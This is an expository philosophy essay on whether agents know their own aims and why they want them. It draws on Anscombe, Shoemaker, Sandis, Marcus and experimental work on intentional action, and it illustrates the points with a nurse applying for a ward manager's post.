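# Knowing What One Is Pursuing and Knowing Why One Wants It

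## Four questions about an agent's aims

In philosophy, self-knowledge means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, believes or wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have thought it markedly different from knowledge of the outside world, though they still disagree about what the difference is. Self-knowledge includes knowledge of one's aims. An aim, or objective, is whatever an agent is trying to bring about. An agent who plans towards an aim seems bound to have at least a rough idea of what it is, but a person can plan very well while being quite ignorant of how they came to want it.

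Take a nurse who works on a surgical ward. One evening she sits at her kitchen table filling in an application for a ward manager's post in another city. A friend who finds her there could ask her four things:

1. What is she doing? Applying for a job.
2. What is she after? The post, and the move that comes with it.
3. What does she see in it? She would run a ward her own way and have a say over staffing, which she lacks now.
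4. What caused her to see it that way? Years of working under bad managers, she thinks.

Suppose the last answer is false. The nurse used to think of management as paperwork, and she put up with the same bad managers without ever looking at a job advertisement. Then, three months ago, her younger sister won a promotion, and running a ward began to seem worthwhile. Without that news, she would still think of it as paperwork. She remembers the promotion but does not connect it with the form in front of her.

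She correctly answered the questions about her action, her aim and its appeal at once, without watching herself type or consulting a diary. Her answer about the cause came just as quickly and felt just as certain, but it was wrong. To correct it, she would have to compare dates and ask what changed in the spring, which her friend could do equally well. Her mistake is a small case of confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false explanation of one's own choice or attitude.

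### Wants, intentions and final aims

A want is, roughly, a state that inclines an agent to bring something about. On the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), wanting something is nothing more than being disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories explain wanting mainly in terms of pleasure, or of the way the thing wanted appears good. On any of these theories, a person can want something and never act on it, as with the nurse, who has wanted for years to live by the sea and has done nothing about it.

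An intention adds commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out Michael Bratman's account, on which an intention controls conduct, tends to persist without being reconsidered, and provides a starting point for reasoning about means. Once the nurse intends to apply, she stops asking whether to apply and starts asking who will write her a reference. Intentions of this kind are usually partial plans, so she doesn't yet need to decide where she would live. Philosophers mostly agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, if "want" is understood broadly enough to include someone who acts reluctantly from duty and has no appetite for the act.

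The nurse's application is a means to an interview, and the interview is a means to the post. Such a series has to end in something the agent pursues for its own sake, which is a final aim. The same thing can be both a means and a final aim. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. One thing can also be an instance of another. If the nurse wants independence at work, running her own ward may be what independence would consist in for her, rather than a step towards it. So "What is she after?" can have several true answers, some more closely tied to the application than others.

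### Reasons and causes

The word "reason" has at least three senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them using the case of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. No fact about her favours the killing, so he has no normative reason for it. His motivating reason, the consideration in light of which he acts, is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she has been unfaithful. On this usage a goal is not a motivating reason, because a goal is not a consideration, so the nurse's aim and its appeal need separate questions. Her aim is the post, and her reason for pursuing it is that she would have a say over staffing.

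Many philosophers hold that anyone who acts for a reason sees some good in the action. Elizabeth Anscombe called the description under which an agent sees some good in what she wants a "desirability characterisation". Critics of the view point to people who smash a household appliance in a rage while seeing no good in doing so. Defenders point to an imaginary man, adapted from Warren Quinn, who turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to and sees no good in it. He seems not to be acting for a reason. The nurse, unlike him, can say what she sees in the post, and her friend will understand why anyone might want it.

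The cause of a motive is whatever explains how an agent came to have a want, whether or not the agent counts it as a reason. In ordinary speech, people confuse this cause with the agent's reason, because "Why do you want it?" can be a question about either. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that psychologists have confused them too. He imagines a Professor Moody, whose moods affect his marking although he believes that he marks on merit alone. Moody finds a passing reference in an essay pedestrian, but would have found it imaginative in another mood. His mood explains why the reference struck him as a fault, but it is not a consideration he weighed. Sandis compares the confusion to moving from "the reason for the cow's death was BSE" to "the cow's reason for dying was BSE".

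He also offers a test. A stated reason is idle only if the agent would have done the same no matter what she took her reason to be. The nurse's reason is not idle, because she would tear up the form if she learned that managers at the new hospital have no say over staffing. Her sister's promotion influenced her by making the post look attractive to her, so its influence is compatible with her stated reason being her real one.

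The distinction shows that finding a hidden cause does not by itself refute the reason an agent gives. It cannot show that people generally give their reasons correctly, and Sandis does not claim that they are infallible, only that no evidence has shown systematic error. Some hidden influences are also arguably aims, not just causes. Sandis discusses a passage from Edward Bernays, an early theorist of propaganda, about a man who thinks he wants a car for getting about but may really want a symbol of his success. Sandis holds that such hidden motives typically explain why people have the reasons they have. But if the man would turn down a cheaper car that ran better, status seems to be part of what he is after. His stated aim, the one he reports when asked, would then differ from his operative aim, the one that guides his choices.

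The nurse's case could have gone the same way. Suppose her aim is to outrank her sister, and she would lose interest in the post if her family could never hear of it. Then her answer about her aim would be wrong or badly incomplete, and the promotion would be part of her plan as well as part of the plan's history. In the original case, she would still want the post even if her family could never hear of it.

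*The transparency method and knowing our reasons* (2019) makes a related distinction between knowing that one believes something and knowing the reason for which one believes it. Keeling, in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues, against the usual assumption, that confabulation gives grounds for thinking that people have distinctive access to why they have their attitudes. On her account, people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes by the reasons that motivate them. Even if she is right, these explanations cite motivating reasons, so her account would help explain the nurse's ready answer about the appeal of the post but would do little to explain the nurse's answer about its cause.

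### Four pictures of how an agent knows

Introspection here means a way of detecting one's own mental states that nobody else can use to detect them. Philosophers disagree about whether people have this ability and how much of self-knowledge it explains, and four views dominate the debate.

According to the inner-detection view, which goes back to Locke, the mind has something like a sense turned inward. David Armstrong described it as a self-scanning process that takes a mental state as input and produces a belief about that state. On this view, the nurse knows she wants the post because some mechanism in her detects the want. The link between the want and her belief about it is merely causal, so it could in principle fail.

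On the inference picture, people have no special sense for their own minds. Peter Carruthers holds that they read their own minds with the same system they use to read other people's. He thinks this system works from sensory evidence, including the words that run through their heads, and from what they know of the situation. On this view, the nurse has more evidence about her own mind than her friend does, but both make the same kind of inference.

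Transparency is the idea that one answers a question about one's own mind by looking at the world. In Gareth Evans's example, a person answers the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" by considering whether there will be one. Alex Byrne turns this into a rule of inference, from "p" to "I believe that p". The rule cannot lead to a false result, because nobody reasons from a premise without believing it. It is much more doubtful that anything similar works for wants, and several critics deny that it does.

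Richard Moran and Tyler Burge defend different versions of the rational-agency view, which holds that believing and intending are things people do for reasons, and that this entitles them to say what they believe or intend. On this view, the nurse knows her intention because she made up her mind. If she could discover it only by observing herself, she would be alienated from it. Gertler points out in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* that agency theorists and empiricists disagree about what justifies self-knowledge, not about how people get it, so both sides can accept transparency. She also notes an oddity that agency theorists have to explain. Knowledge ordinarily depends on the thing known, as a belief about where the dog is should depend on where the dog is, but in agency the thing depends on the agent.

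These accounts can be compatible. Some concern sensations and others only beliefs and intentions, and a person might well use more than one method. But none gives the nurse privileged access to the effect of her sister's promotion on her desire for the post. An inner detector would register her current desire but not its history. If she uses the transparency method, she considers the merits of the post rather than the origin of her desire. Making up her mind settles what she will do, but not how the post came to attract her. She can infer the cause, but only as well as her evidence and her ideas about what moves people allow.

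### Four strengths of one claim

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of action, an agent who pursues a chosen goal is immediately aware both of what he is doing and of the end at which he aims it. Put like that, the thought sounds nearly undeniable, and it is easy to slide from it to something much larger. Four claims need separating, where deliberation means reasoning about what to do, including the choice of means:

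1. A deliberating agent represents an aim.
2. It knows that this is its aim.
3. It knows all its aims.
4. It knows why it has them.

To represent an aim, an agent needs only something in its planning that stands for the outcome. Without that, there would be no outcome to find means to. An agent that knows the aim is its own must also have the idea of an aim and apply it to itself correctly. A rat that runs from a cat wants to get away, presumably without any thought about its wants. The nurse might spend an hour working out how a colleague could get into medical school. Her reasoning would contain an aim and a search for means to it, but the aim would be the colleague's. She doesn't need to be infallible to know that an aim is hers, any more than she does to know where she left her keys.

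The claim that an agent knows all its aims is close to what philosophers call omniscience about one's own mind, the thesis that being in a mental state is enough for knowing that one is in it. Few if any philosophers now defend that thesis for all mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist's claim that she distrusts her mother when in fact she trusts her. Kate has a false belief about her attitude and is also unaware of the attitude she has. Wants can go unnoticed too. A wish for a new inkstand might make someone clumsy enough to break the old one, even if the person never consciously thinks about or feels that wish. Similarly, the nurse could have a clear grasp of the post and still not notice that a wish to live further from her mother has narrowed her search to distant cities.

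Quassim Cassam distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks, from substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing one's character or deepest values. According to the review of *Self-Knowledge for Humans* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he complains that philosophers have discussed almost nothing but the trivial kind. People's success at knowing trivial things about themselves is poor evidence that they know their final aims.

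The claim about knowing why is ambiguous because "why" is ambiguous. If it means that agents know what they see in their aims, it is plausible for a great many of them. If it means that they know what caused those aims to attract them, the nurse is a counterexample. The claim is also not simply a stronger version of the previous one. A friend might explain the promotion's role to her, and she would then know the cause of this want but still be unaware of other wants she has.

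The defensible versions are among the weaker ones. A deliberating agent represents an aim and, if it has the idea of an aim, ordinarily knows that this one is its own. Evidence against a stronger claim does not refute a weaker one, so the later sections test each claim separately.

### Knowing an aim in general

Even the modest version needs a qualification, since agents often know what they are after only "in general". They have a broad, accurate description of it but not the details.

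Sometimes an aim has no further details to know. W. V. Quine observed that a person who wants a sloop may want "mere relief from slooplessness" rather than a particular sloop (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*). The nurse could have begun her search that way, wanting to run a ward somewhere but with no hospital in mind. She would not have been ignorant of which ward she wanted, because she wanted no particular one.

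In other cases the want is more specific than the words for it. *Specifying Desires* (2012) gives the example of Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. That report is true, although only an edible fish big enough for a meal would satisfy her. *Underspecifying Desires* (2023) defends the same point about the verb "want", arguing that catching a fish can be necessary for satisfying a desire without being sufficient. Similarly, the nurse's statement that she wants a ward manager's post is true, even though she would turn one down if it meant permanent nights. She may never have thought about nights. When the question comes up, she may answer at once or have to think, and she may be making up her mind for the first time.

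A description of an aim can be broad, but it must exclude some outcomes to count as knowledge of that aim. "Something good" would fit nearly any outcome, so the nurse could not use it to decide which form to fill in. "A post running a ward" rules out most of the advertisements she reads and is specific enough for her to start looking for ways to get one.

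## How deliberating about means makes an aim known

Once the nurse has decided to seek a post running a ward, she considers how to get it. She could ask her present manager for a reference, or ask a consultant who likes her work. She could mention the staffing trouble on her own ward or leave it out. Each option has advantages and disadvantages only in relation to her aim. If she wanted a quiet year instead, it would be best not to fill in the form.

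An argument about self-knowledge starts from there. It has four steps:

1. To choose a means is to choose it for an end. An agent who compares means must therefore have the end in play, as the thing the means should bring about.
2. An end that plays this part is available to the agent's reasoning. The nurse can draw further conclusions from it, such as that she needs a referee by Friday.
3. If somebody asks what she is after, she can therefore answer by carrying on with the same reasoning. She has no need to look inward.
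4. If she has the idea of an aim, and understands her answer as one about herself, she believes that the post is her aim. Her belief is true, and this is no accident, because the end she reports is the one that steers her choices. So she knows her aim.

The third step extends transparency from beliefs to aims, since the nurse can find out what she is pursuing by thinking about what to do.

The argument covers only aims that an agent is choosing means to achieve. It leaves out wants that lead to no planning, such as the nurse's old wish to live by the sea. It also leaves out a wish that limits her search to distant cities but never appears as an end in her reasoning. Having an end "in play" must also mean more than thinking about it. The nurse could reason about how a colleague might get into medical school, but that reasoning would end in advice, whereas her reasoning about the post ends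 with her filling in a form.

### Anscombe's chain of questions

The argument owes much of its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person can refuse the question by replying "I didn't know I was doing that". Holton's lecture notes on the book, *Anscombe II*, quote her example of a man who may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. The question then applies to his action described as sawing a plank, but not as sawing Smith's plank.

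Someone who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts the question "Why?", just as someone who answers "None" accepts the question of how much money he has in his pocket. But Anscombe thought that if nobody ever had any other answer, neither the question "Why?" nor intentional action would exist. At least some actions must come with a chain of reasons.

Anscombe's best-known chain of "Why?" questions is about a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. As God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* relates, someone has contaminated the source with a slow and deadly poison. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the opening questions. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, the man answers that he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping water, he answers that he is replenishing the house's supply. In Anscombe's full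 version, he has a further answer, that he is poisoning the people who live there.

Each answer redescribes the same arm movements and gives the end to which the item before it is a means. The last answer gives the intention in all of them. So a man who answers the questions in turn goes through his own plan from the bottom up, using only what he already needed to know to work the pump for this purpose.

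Anscombe then changes the case. Suppose the man knows that the water will poison the household but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His movements and his belief about the poison are the same as before, but he is not poisoning anyone intentionally, because poisoning them is no part of his purpose in pumping. If the source ran clean, the poisoner would have no reason to go on, while the indifferent workman would keep pumping until the cistern was full. Anscombe asks whether a man can settle his intentions just by saying what they are. This test implies that he cannot, since someone who claimed to be only doing his job but stopped pumping as soon as the poison ran out would be lying or mistaken.

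Anscombe thought it absurd to suppose that people recite such reasoning to themselves before they act. Her chain describes an order among the things a person is doing, and the order can be there even if the person never ran through it beforehand. In ordinary life, the nurse may pick the consultant over her manager in an instant and still be able to tell her friend what for. But Anscombe finds the order through the agent's own answers, so on her account an end that the agent could not give in reply to "Why?" would hardly count as the intention with which he acted. Anyone who doubts that planners can always state their ends will want support from elsewhere.

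### The cause of what it understands

Anscombe called the knowledge behind such answers practical knowledge and described it, in a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands". This reverses the usual order, in which knowledge depends on the thing known. Anscombe imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record.

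Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, gives a more everyday example. Someone who thinks she is drinking her own coffee, and learns that the cup is her friend's, puts it down and picks up her own instead of just correcting her opinion and drinking on. Campbell also warns against taking "cause" to mean a push that comes before the action. The knowledge helps make the action what it is, because someone who drank her coffee without knowing it would not be drinking it intentionally.

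Eric Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, explains how this works with a walk to the zoo. When a friend rings to ask what he is doing, he says he is walking to the zoo, without looking for evidence in his surroundings or his recent thoughts. He has concluded that going to the zoo is the thing to do, and he can now do other things because he is going there, such as putting on his shoes, watching the path through the park and checking that he has enough money for a ticket. He could do none of this as a means of getting there if he were unaware of where he was going.

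Marcus adds that the walker needs some idea of how to begin, or at least of how to find out. Without it he would have only a wish. So an agent who knows an aim in this way also has the start of a plan. The nurse easily passes this test, while a child who says she is going to live on the moon probably fails it.

Marcus also tries to imagine the opposite. A man walks to the fridge to get some ice cream, unaware that he wants any. He wonders why he is heading that way, then hears himself asking where the scoop is and wonders about that too. Marcus thinks the man would not be acting on a desire. It would be more like a mysterious force taking over his body, since he could not aim any of his movements at the ice cream.

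That seems right about the man as Marcus describes him, but that man lacks both the thought of ice cream as something to get and the thought that he wants it. If he had only the first thought, the mystery would go away. He would think that there is ice cream in the freezer and that the scoop is in the drawer, so he would open the drawer and then the freezer, without thinking about his own wants. The fridge case is therefore good evidence for the first two steps of the argument, that an end must be available to anyone who chooses means to it, but much weaker evidence for the last step. Marcus in any case does not offer it as independent proof, because he assumes from the start that people must know what they are doing to count as doing it.

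### From using an aim to knowing that it is one's own

The weakest step in the argument is the move from reasoning with an aim to believing that one has it, as animal behaviour shows. A rat that finds its usual way to the food blocked will try another. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, accepts that infants, dogs and rats all fit their actions to purposes intelligently, and that they respond to reasons, though never knowingly. He distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact a reasonable way to get an outcome, where the agent cares only about the outcome, from actions that occur partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable. He speaks of acting for reasons only in the second case.

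The route planner in a car is simpler still. It stores a destination, compares roads by travel time and computes a new route when the driver misses a turning. It may even display the destination correctly. But nothing in the program represents the planner itself or the state of having a goal, so the planner has no belief about its aim. An end can therefore guide a search for means, and even be displayed, without any self-knowledge.

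Butterfill's human examples are different because the agent knows the aim but not something else about the action. Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom in order to console him. She knows her purpose but cannot at first say why a kiss should console him, whether by its softness or by the solidarity it shows. In another example, people see the last bus about to leave and start running. They may never have considered whether they were running to reach it in time or to catch the driver's eye, and may have felt only dismay at the thought of missing it, but they would still have said that they were trying to catch the bus. So adults can quite easily act unreflectively while knowing their aim. Butterfill's distinction establishes that purposive action does not in general require knowledge of the aim, but it does not provide an example of an adult who plans towards something and cannot say what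 it is.

Unlike the rat, Marcus's adult walker seems to use a premise about himself. He checks his wallet because *he is going to the zoo*. A sceptic could reply that he need only think that the zoo charges for entry. If the zoo is already fixed as his destination, that thought is enough to make him check his wallet, and he needs no thought about himself.

The sceptic may be right about a single errand, but doing without the first person is harder when a plan has to fit with other plans. The nurse's sister asks her to take over the care of their father from January, and her manager wants to know whether to put her down for a training course. To answer either of them, she has to treat her application as a fact about what she is going to do and compare it with other such facts. A planner who could never represent her aims as her own could not notice that two of them conflicted, make promises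 based on them or explain herself to people whose help she needed. Someone could still reason towards an end without believing that it is hers, but anybody whose life involves other people as much as the nurse's does needs little more to reach that belief.

Campbell offers a way to close the gap without a belief. She builds on John Hyman's account of knowledge as the ability to use a fact as a reason. She suggests that a belief underlies this ability in most knowledge, but an intention underlies it in practical knowledge. If the nurse can turn down the training course because she is applying elsewhere, she can use the fact that she is applying as a reason, and so she knows it, whatever further beliefs she has about herself, if any. Accepting this account means giving up the orthodox view that all knowledge involves belief, which many philosophers will refuse to do. The account would not give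 the rat self-knowledge, because although the rat can make use of where the cat is, it would need some way of thinking about itself to make use of the fact that it is running away.

So the idea of an aim has to come from somewhere other than the planning. The argument makes it reasonable to expect that a creature with that idea and ordinary reasoning will know its aim. But it leaves open whether a rational creature could have the idea and still be what Sydney Shoemaker called self-blind, with no first-person way of applying it.

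### Doubts about success

Anscombe claimed more than the four steps show. In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock states Anscombe's thesis as the principle that, necessarily, anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it. The principle covers the deed as well as the aim. If the man at the pump knows that he is replenishing the water supply, he knows that water is getting into the cistern, which depends on the pipes as well as on him.

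Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, defends the thesis in its strongest form. Anscombe had explained practical knowledge through an imaginary director who puts up a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports from the site. On Özaltun's reading, this director knows how the building itself is progressing. If agents knew only their own intentions or attempts, it would be hard to understand how events in the world are things they do. The difficulty, as Anscombe saw, is to explain what happens to the director's knowledge if the workmen ignore him.

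Donald Davidson's counterexample raises the same difficulty. A man presses hard on a page to make ten legible copies with carbon paper, the inked sheets once placed between pages to duplicate a document by pressure. He has no confidence that all ten are coming out. Davidson held that if they are, the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally, even though he doesn't know that he is. But the man does know what he is trying to do. In another version, Davidson wrote that "all he knows is that he is trying", and that is enough for him to know his aim, because nobody can know that he is trying to make ten copies without knowing that ten copies are what he is trying to make.

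Some defenders of Anscombe have tried to save the whole principle. Michael Thompson points out that a copier can normally check his sheets and try again until he has ten good copies, and that he knows all along that he is doing this. If the copier gets only one chance, Thompson thinks that his producing ten good copies would be no more intentional than winning the lottery after buying a ticket. Will Small compares this copier to an unfit runner attempting a four-minute mile, who may hope to do it but can hardly intend to.

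Marcus (2018), in *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment*, suggests that a careful agent's intention includes checking for the failures he could expect. Marcus also separates knowing what one is up to from knowing that one is succeeding. Suppose an agent is building a Lego penguin when his sister rings. He can tell her what he is doing without looking at it, but to judge whether the penguin will be finished, he has to look, as she would. On this view, the knowledge special to agents is knowledge of what they are up to, which is close to what the argument about aims depends on.

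Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, think the comparison with lotteries fails for skilled people who often miss. Their main example is the baseball player Albert Pujols, who hit .359 in 2003, when the average major-league player hit .263. They argue that he got many of his 212 hits that year intentionally, because years of practice gave him a control over the swing that other players lacked. But he could not usually have known in mid-swing that he was getting a hit, because he failed nearly two times in three. They guess that a way of forming beliefs has to be right about nine times in ten to yield knowledge, whereas an action can be intentional even when the risk of failure is much higher. Cooks who try to crack an egg without spilling any down the side of the bowl are often in the same position as Pujols.

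A subtler defence is that the batter knows his chances. Carlotta Pavese proposes that for someone to succeed intentionally, there must be some method they knew was sufficiently likely to work. Shepherd and Carter answer with the example of Ticha, a good basketball player who underrates herself. She has an even chance of making a shot but thinks it is about one in four. She makes it, surely intentionally, though her belief about the odds was false. This seems a fair reply to Pavese, and the baseball case looks like a better counterexample than Davidson's, since skill explains the result.

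However, none of these people is in doubt about their aim. Pujols wants a hit, and Ticha wants the ball in the basket. Shepherd and Carter leave open the fallback view that an agent must know what she is doing under some description, and "trying to get a hit" is an obvious candidate for that description.

In *Intentional Action Without Knowledge*, Vekony, Mele and Rose asked people with no stake in the theory about this in two experiments, each with 250 adults in the United States. Each participant read one of five short stories and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story about skill, Andy, who makes 92% of his free throws, takes a shot. The ball goes in, but he cannot tell, because lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns out every sound as the ball leaves his hands. In the stories about habit, Suzy locks her door, turns off her coffee machine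 or kisses her son while thinking about something else, and afterwards wonders whether she did it.

| Average rating | Skilled shots | Habitual acts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knew she or he was doing it | 2.38 | 3.32 |
| The agent was aware of doing it | 2.20 | 3.05 |
| The agent did it intentionally | 5.06 | 4.88 |

Participants thus tended to call the acts intentional while denying that the agents knew of them, although for a golf shot the rating for intention was not reliably above the midpoint of 4. Vekony and colleagues think Anscombe's defenders need to explain such judgments, though they do not think the judgments settle the philosophical question. Knowledge does still affect ordinary judgments about intentional action. Pavese, Henne and Beddor, in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, report experiments in which the kind of luck that undermines knowledge also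 seems to undermine intentional action. The stories about skill also concern only whether the agent knows he has succeeded. Andy lost sight of the ball, but nobody asked the participants whether he knew what he had been trying to do with it.

### Habit and repression

Suzy's case goes further because she seems to have missed the whole act, not just its result. Even among the 133 participants who denied her both knowledge and awareness, the average rating for intention was 4.38, above the midpoint. But the stories don't distinguish being unaware of an act at the time from being unable to remember it later. Had someone stopped Suzy with the key in the lock and asked what she was doing, she would very likely have said "locking the door". A defender can say that she knew it without attending to it. This is harder to say of a driver Sarah Paul imagines, who signals a turn out of habit and would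 have to look at the dashboard to find out that the signal was on.

Even so, neither woman is choosing means. Suzy worked out long ago how to keep her flat safe, and she now acts from habit. Habit is an exception to the claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing, but it doesn't weaken the argument from deliberation.

Repression is a harder case for that argument. Marcus imagines a man who represses his knowledge that his girlfriend wants to leave him. He goes running at the times she usually calls, and explains that he just felt the urge. Marcus holds that the man cannot think of running as his means of avoiding the break-up. If a therapist persuaded him that he was avoiding it, he would know this about himself only as an outsider might. He could not ask himself how else to avoid the break-up, and so could not plan towards that aim.

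Yet suppose she starts calling at eight instead of six, and his runs move to eight. Something is then adjusting his conduct to an end that he cannot state. Marcus allows a related case, in which a man habitually finishes his brother's sentences in order to undermine him but tells himself that he is being helpful. Marcus requires that the man once saw what the habit did to his brother. We can extend the case by imagining that he thinks hard about new ways to help and always settles on ones that humiliate his brother. He would know the aim he was deliberating towards, which is to help, but another aim would be shaping his choices. The four steps secure knowledge of an end that an agent reasons from, but they cannot guarantee that no other end influences the choice.

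### Gradual change

Piñeros Glasscock attacks the principle without relying on luck, habit or repression. He adapts an argument that Timothy Williamson first used about feeling cold. Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from the river Acheron. The water is clean at noon and grows steadily filthier, until by midnight it is much dirtier than the floors. Sisyphus mops throughout and pays full attention. Divide the day into milliseconds and consider four claims:

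1. At noon Sisyphus is cleaning the floors and knows it.
2. If he knows at one moment that he is cleaning, he is still cleaning a millisecond later.
3. Whenever he is intentionally cleaning, he knows it.
4. At midnight he is not cleaning the floors.

The first two claims imply that he is still cleaning one millisecond after noon. The third implies that he knows this, so the second implies that he is cleaning a millisecond later, and so on until midnight, which contradicts the fourth. Piñeros Glasscock rejects the third claim, which is Anscombe's principle. He defends the second by arguing that knowledge cannot be true by accident. Sisyphus cannot tell one millisecond from the next, so if his cleaning were about to stop, his belief that he was cleaning would be right only by luck.

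*Comment on Action and Luminosity* (Blog of the APA, 2018) raises a worry about extending Williamson's argument from feelings to actions. The argument assumes that finding out whether something is so makes no difference to whether it is so, but a person who attends to what she is doing may do it better as a result. To meet this worry, the Sisyphus example has him paying full attention throughout the day. Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, respond by reformulating the knowledge condition so that it no longer implies that agents can always tell what they are doing. Schwenkler (2015), in *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”*, gives up Anscombe's claim that agents always know what they are doing without observation, which he thinks she made because she likened limited human agents to God.

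Sisyphus loses track of the water, but he could say at any point in the afternoon that he was trying to clean the floors. Piñeros Glasscock, however, extends the argument to trying. A patient, tired from a double shift, lies in bed and agrees to keep moving her finger for as long as she can. Her movements weaken and become occasional, and then she falls asleep. At some point her trying fades into a mere whim. Just before it does, she is still trying, but her belief that she is trying would be too close to error to count as knowledge.

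This objection does apply to knowledge of the aim, but, as Piñeros Glasscock grants, it is less secure than the one about the floors. A person who believes she is cleaning can be wrong because the water is dirty, but someone might argue that a person who believes she is trying could not easily be wrong, because the belief and the trying go together. If the objection stands, it shows that a person can have an aim without knowing that she still has it. She knows what the aim is, since moving her finger is the only thing in the case for her to be trying to do.

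Deliberation can fade in the same way. Late one evening the nurse is comparing advertisements and working out train times for interviews. As she gets sleepier, her thoughts drift from train times to how she would arrange her office, and by midnight she is daydreaming. For some moments in between, it may be impossible to tell whether she is still looking for a post or only enjoying the idea of one. An hour earlier, when she was trying to fit two interviews into one day, she could have said which she was doing.

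## Whether a rational agent could be blind to its own wants

Shoemaker argued, in papers spanning several decades, that no rational creature could be self-blind.

A self-blind person understands what beliefs, wants and intentions are. She can wonder whether she wants to move to another city, but she has to study her own behaviour to find out, as a friend would. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, compares her to a colour-blind person, who can still learn about colours from a book. The condition has to be total. *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) mentions a wounded soldier who does not notice his pain until the battle is over. He is not self-blind, because he notices other pains. A rat is not self-blind either, because it has no idea of what a want is. Nobody seems to have found a clear clinical case.

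Shoemaker argued against the view that people detect their own mental states with an inner sense. A person's eyes can fail while her intelligence stays intact. If she knew her wants through an inner sense, it could presumably fail in the same way, leaving her self-blind. Shoemaker thought this impossible, so he rejected the inner sense. But in *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, Shoemaker (2010) also declined to support the opposite view, which he called Cartesian, that the mind is transparent to itself. He accepted that people can be in a particular mental state without knowing it.

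### George and Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although the sentence could easily be true. Shoemaker built his best-known argument on this. He imagined George, who is self-blind but as intelligent and rational as anyone else. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, and Parrott set out the steps:

1. George understands what belief is, so he sees that something is wrong with Moore's sentence. Being rational, he avoids saying such things.
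2. He also sees that he should answer "Do you believe that it is raining?" just as he would answer "Is it raining?"
3. He knows that people say "I believe" when they are not quite sure. If he has only a hunch that his keys are in the office, he says "I believe they're in the office".
4. So nothing he says or does would reveal that he is self-blind.
5. If self-blind people would behave exactly like everyone else, we could not be sure that self-blindness is not the normal human condition. Shoemaker found this absurd and concluded that George could not be self-blind after all.

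Shoemaker thought there is more to having self-knowledge than behaving as if one had it. He relied partly on evolution, arguing that it would be bizarre for natural selection to give people an inner sense that made no difference to what they did.

### Cooperation, action and deliberation

Shoemaker also argued that people need self-knowledge to work together. Fricke (2012), in *Racionalidad y autoconocimiento en Shoemaker*, illustrates the argument with someone who has announced that he is making pancakes and then says there is no milk in the fridge. On Shoemaker's view, the speaker says this to let his companion know what he believes, and he could not intend that unless he thought he believed it. He must also know his beliefs and aims directly, because if he had to work them out from his own behaviour, his companion could usually do so just as quickly and would have no need to ask him.

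Fricke replies that people can cooperate by talking about the milk, the fridge, the oven and the clock, without discussing their beliefs. They can reveal their plans in the same way, as when a chess player says that her only option is to move her king. Fricke adds that someone who knew himself only by observation would still have observed himself far more than anyone else had, so his reports about himself would be worth having.

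These replies work better for beliefs than for aims. Fricke assumes that the partners have already agreed on a goal and only need to divide the work. Before that, they have to find out whether they want the same thing. If two friends are planning a holiday and one says that the coast would be best, the other needs to know whether she means that the weather is better there or that she would like to go, because they can bargain only over preferences.

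Another of Shoemaker's arguments starts from action. Suppose George believes that the shop shuts at six, so he hurries. He knows that he is acting as someone with that belief would act, and he may find it useful to tell a companion that he believes it. He could reason about his wants in the same way. If he is hurrying to buy flour, he is acting as someone who wants flour would. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* objects that George may still lack introspective access to his beliefs, since he has had to infer what they are. Shoemaker answered that people obviously don't go through this reasoning. He meant only that a creature's ordinary beliefs, together with its intelligence, rationality and concepts, are enough to explain why it talks about its beliefs as people do.

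Shoemaker's argument from deliberation concerns changing one's mind. Suppose George believes that the shop is open and that its lights are on whenever it is open, then sees that the windows are dark. These three claims cannot all be true. Shoemaker held that George can see that he has a problem only if he is aware that he believes, or is inclined to believe, all three, because inconsistent claims are a problem only for the person who believes them.

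Fricke doubts this, because a person can see that a figure is a circle without knowing that all its points are the same distance from the centre. Similarly, George might just think that either the shop is shut or the lights are broken. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a set of seminar notes, raises the objection that people could revise their beliefs automatically. It also gives the reply that only beliefs about one's own beliefs could make sense of deliberate steps to remove an inconsistency, such as running another experiment. But George might try the shop door simply because he wants to know whether it is open.

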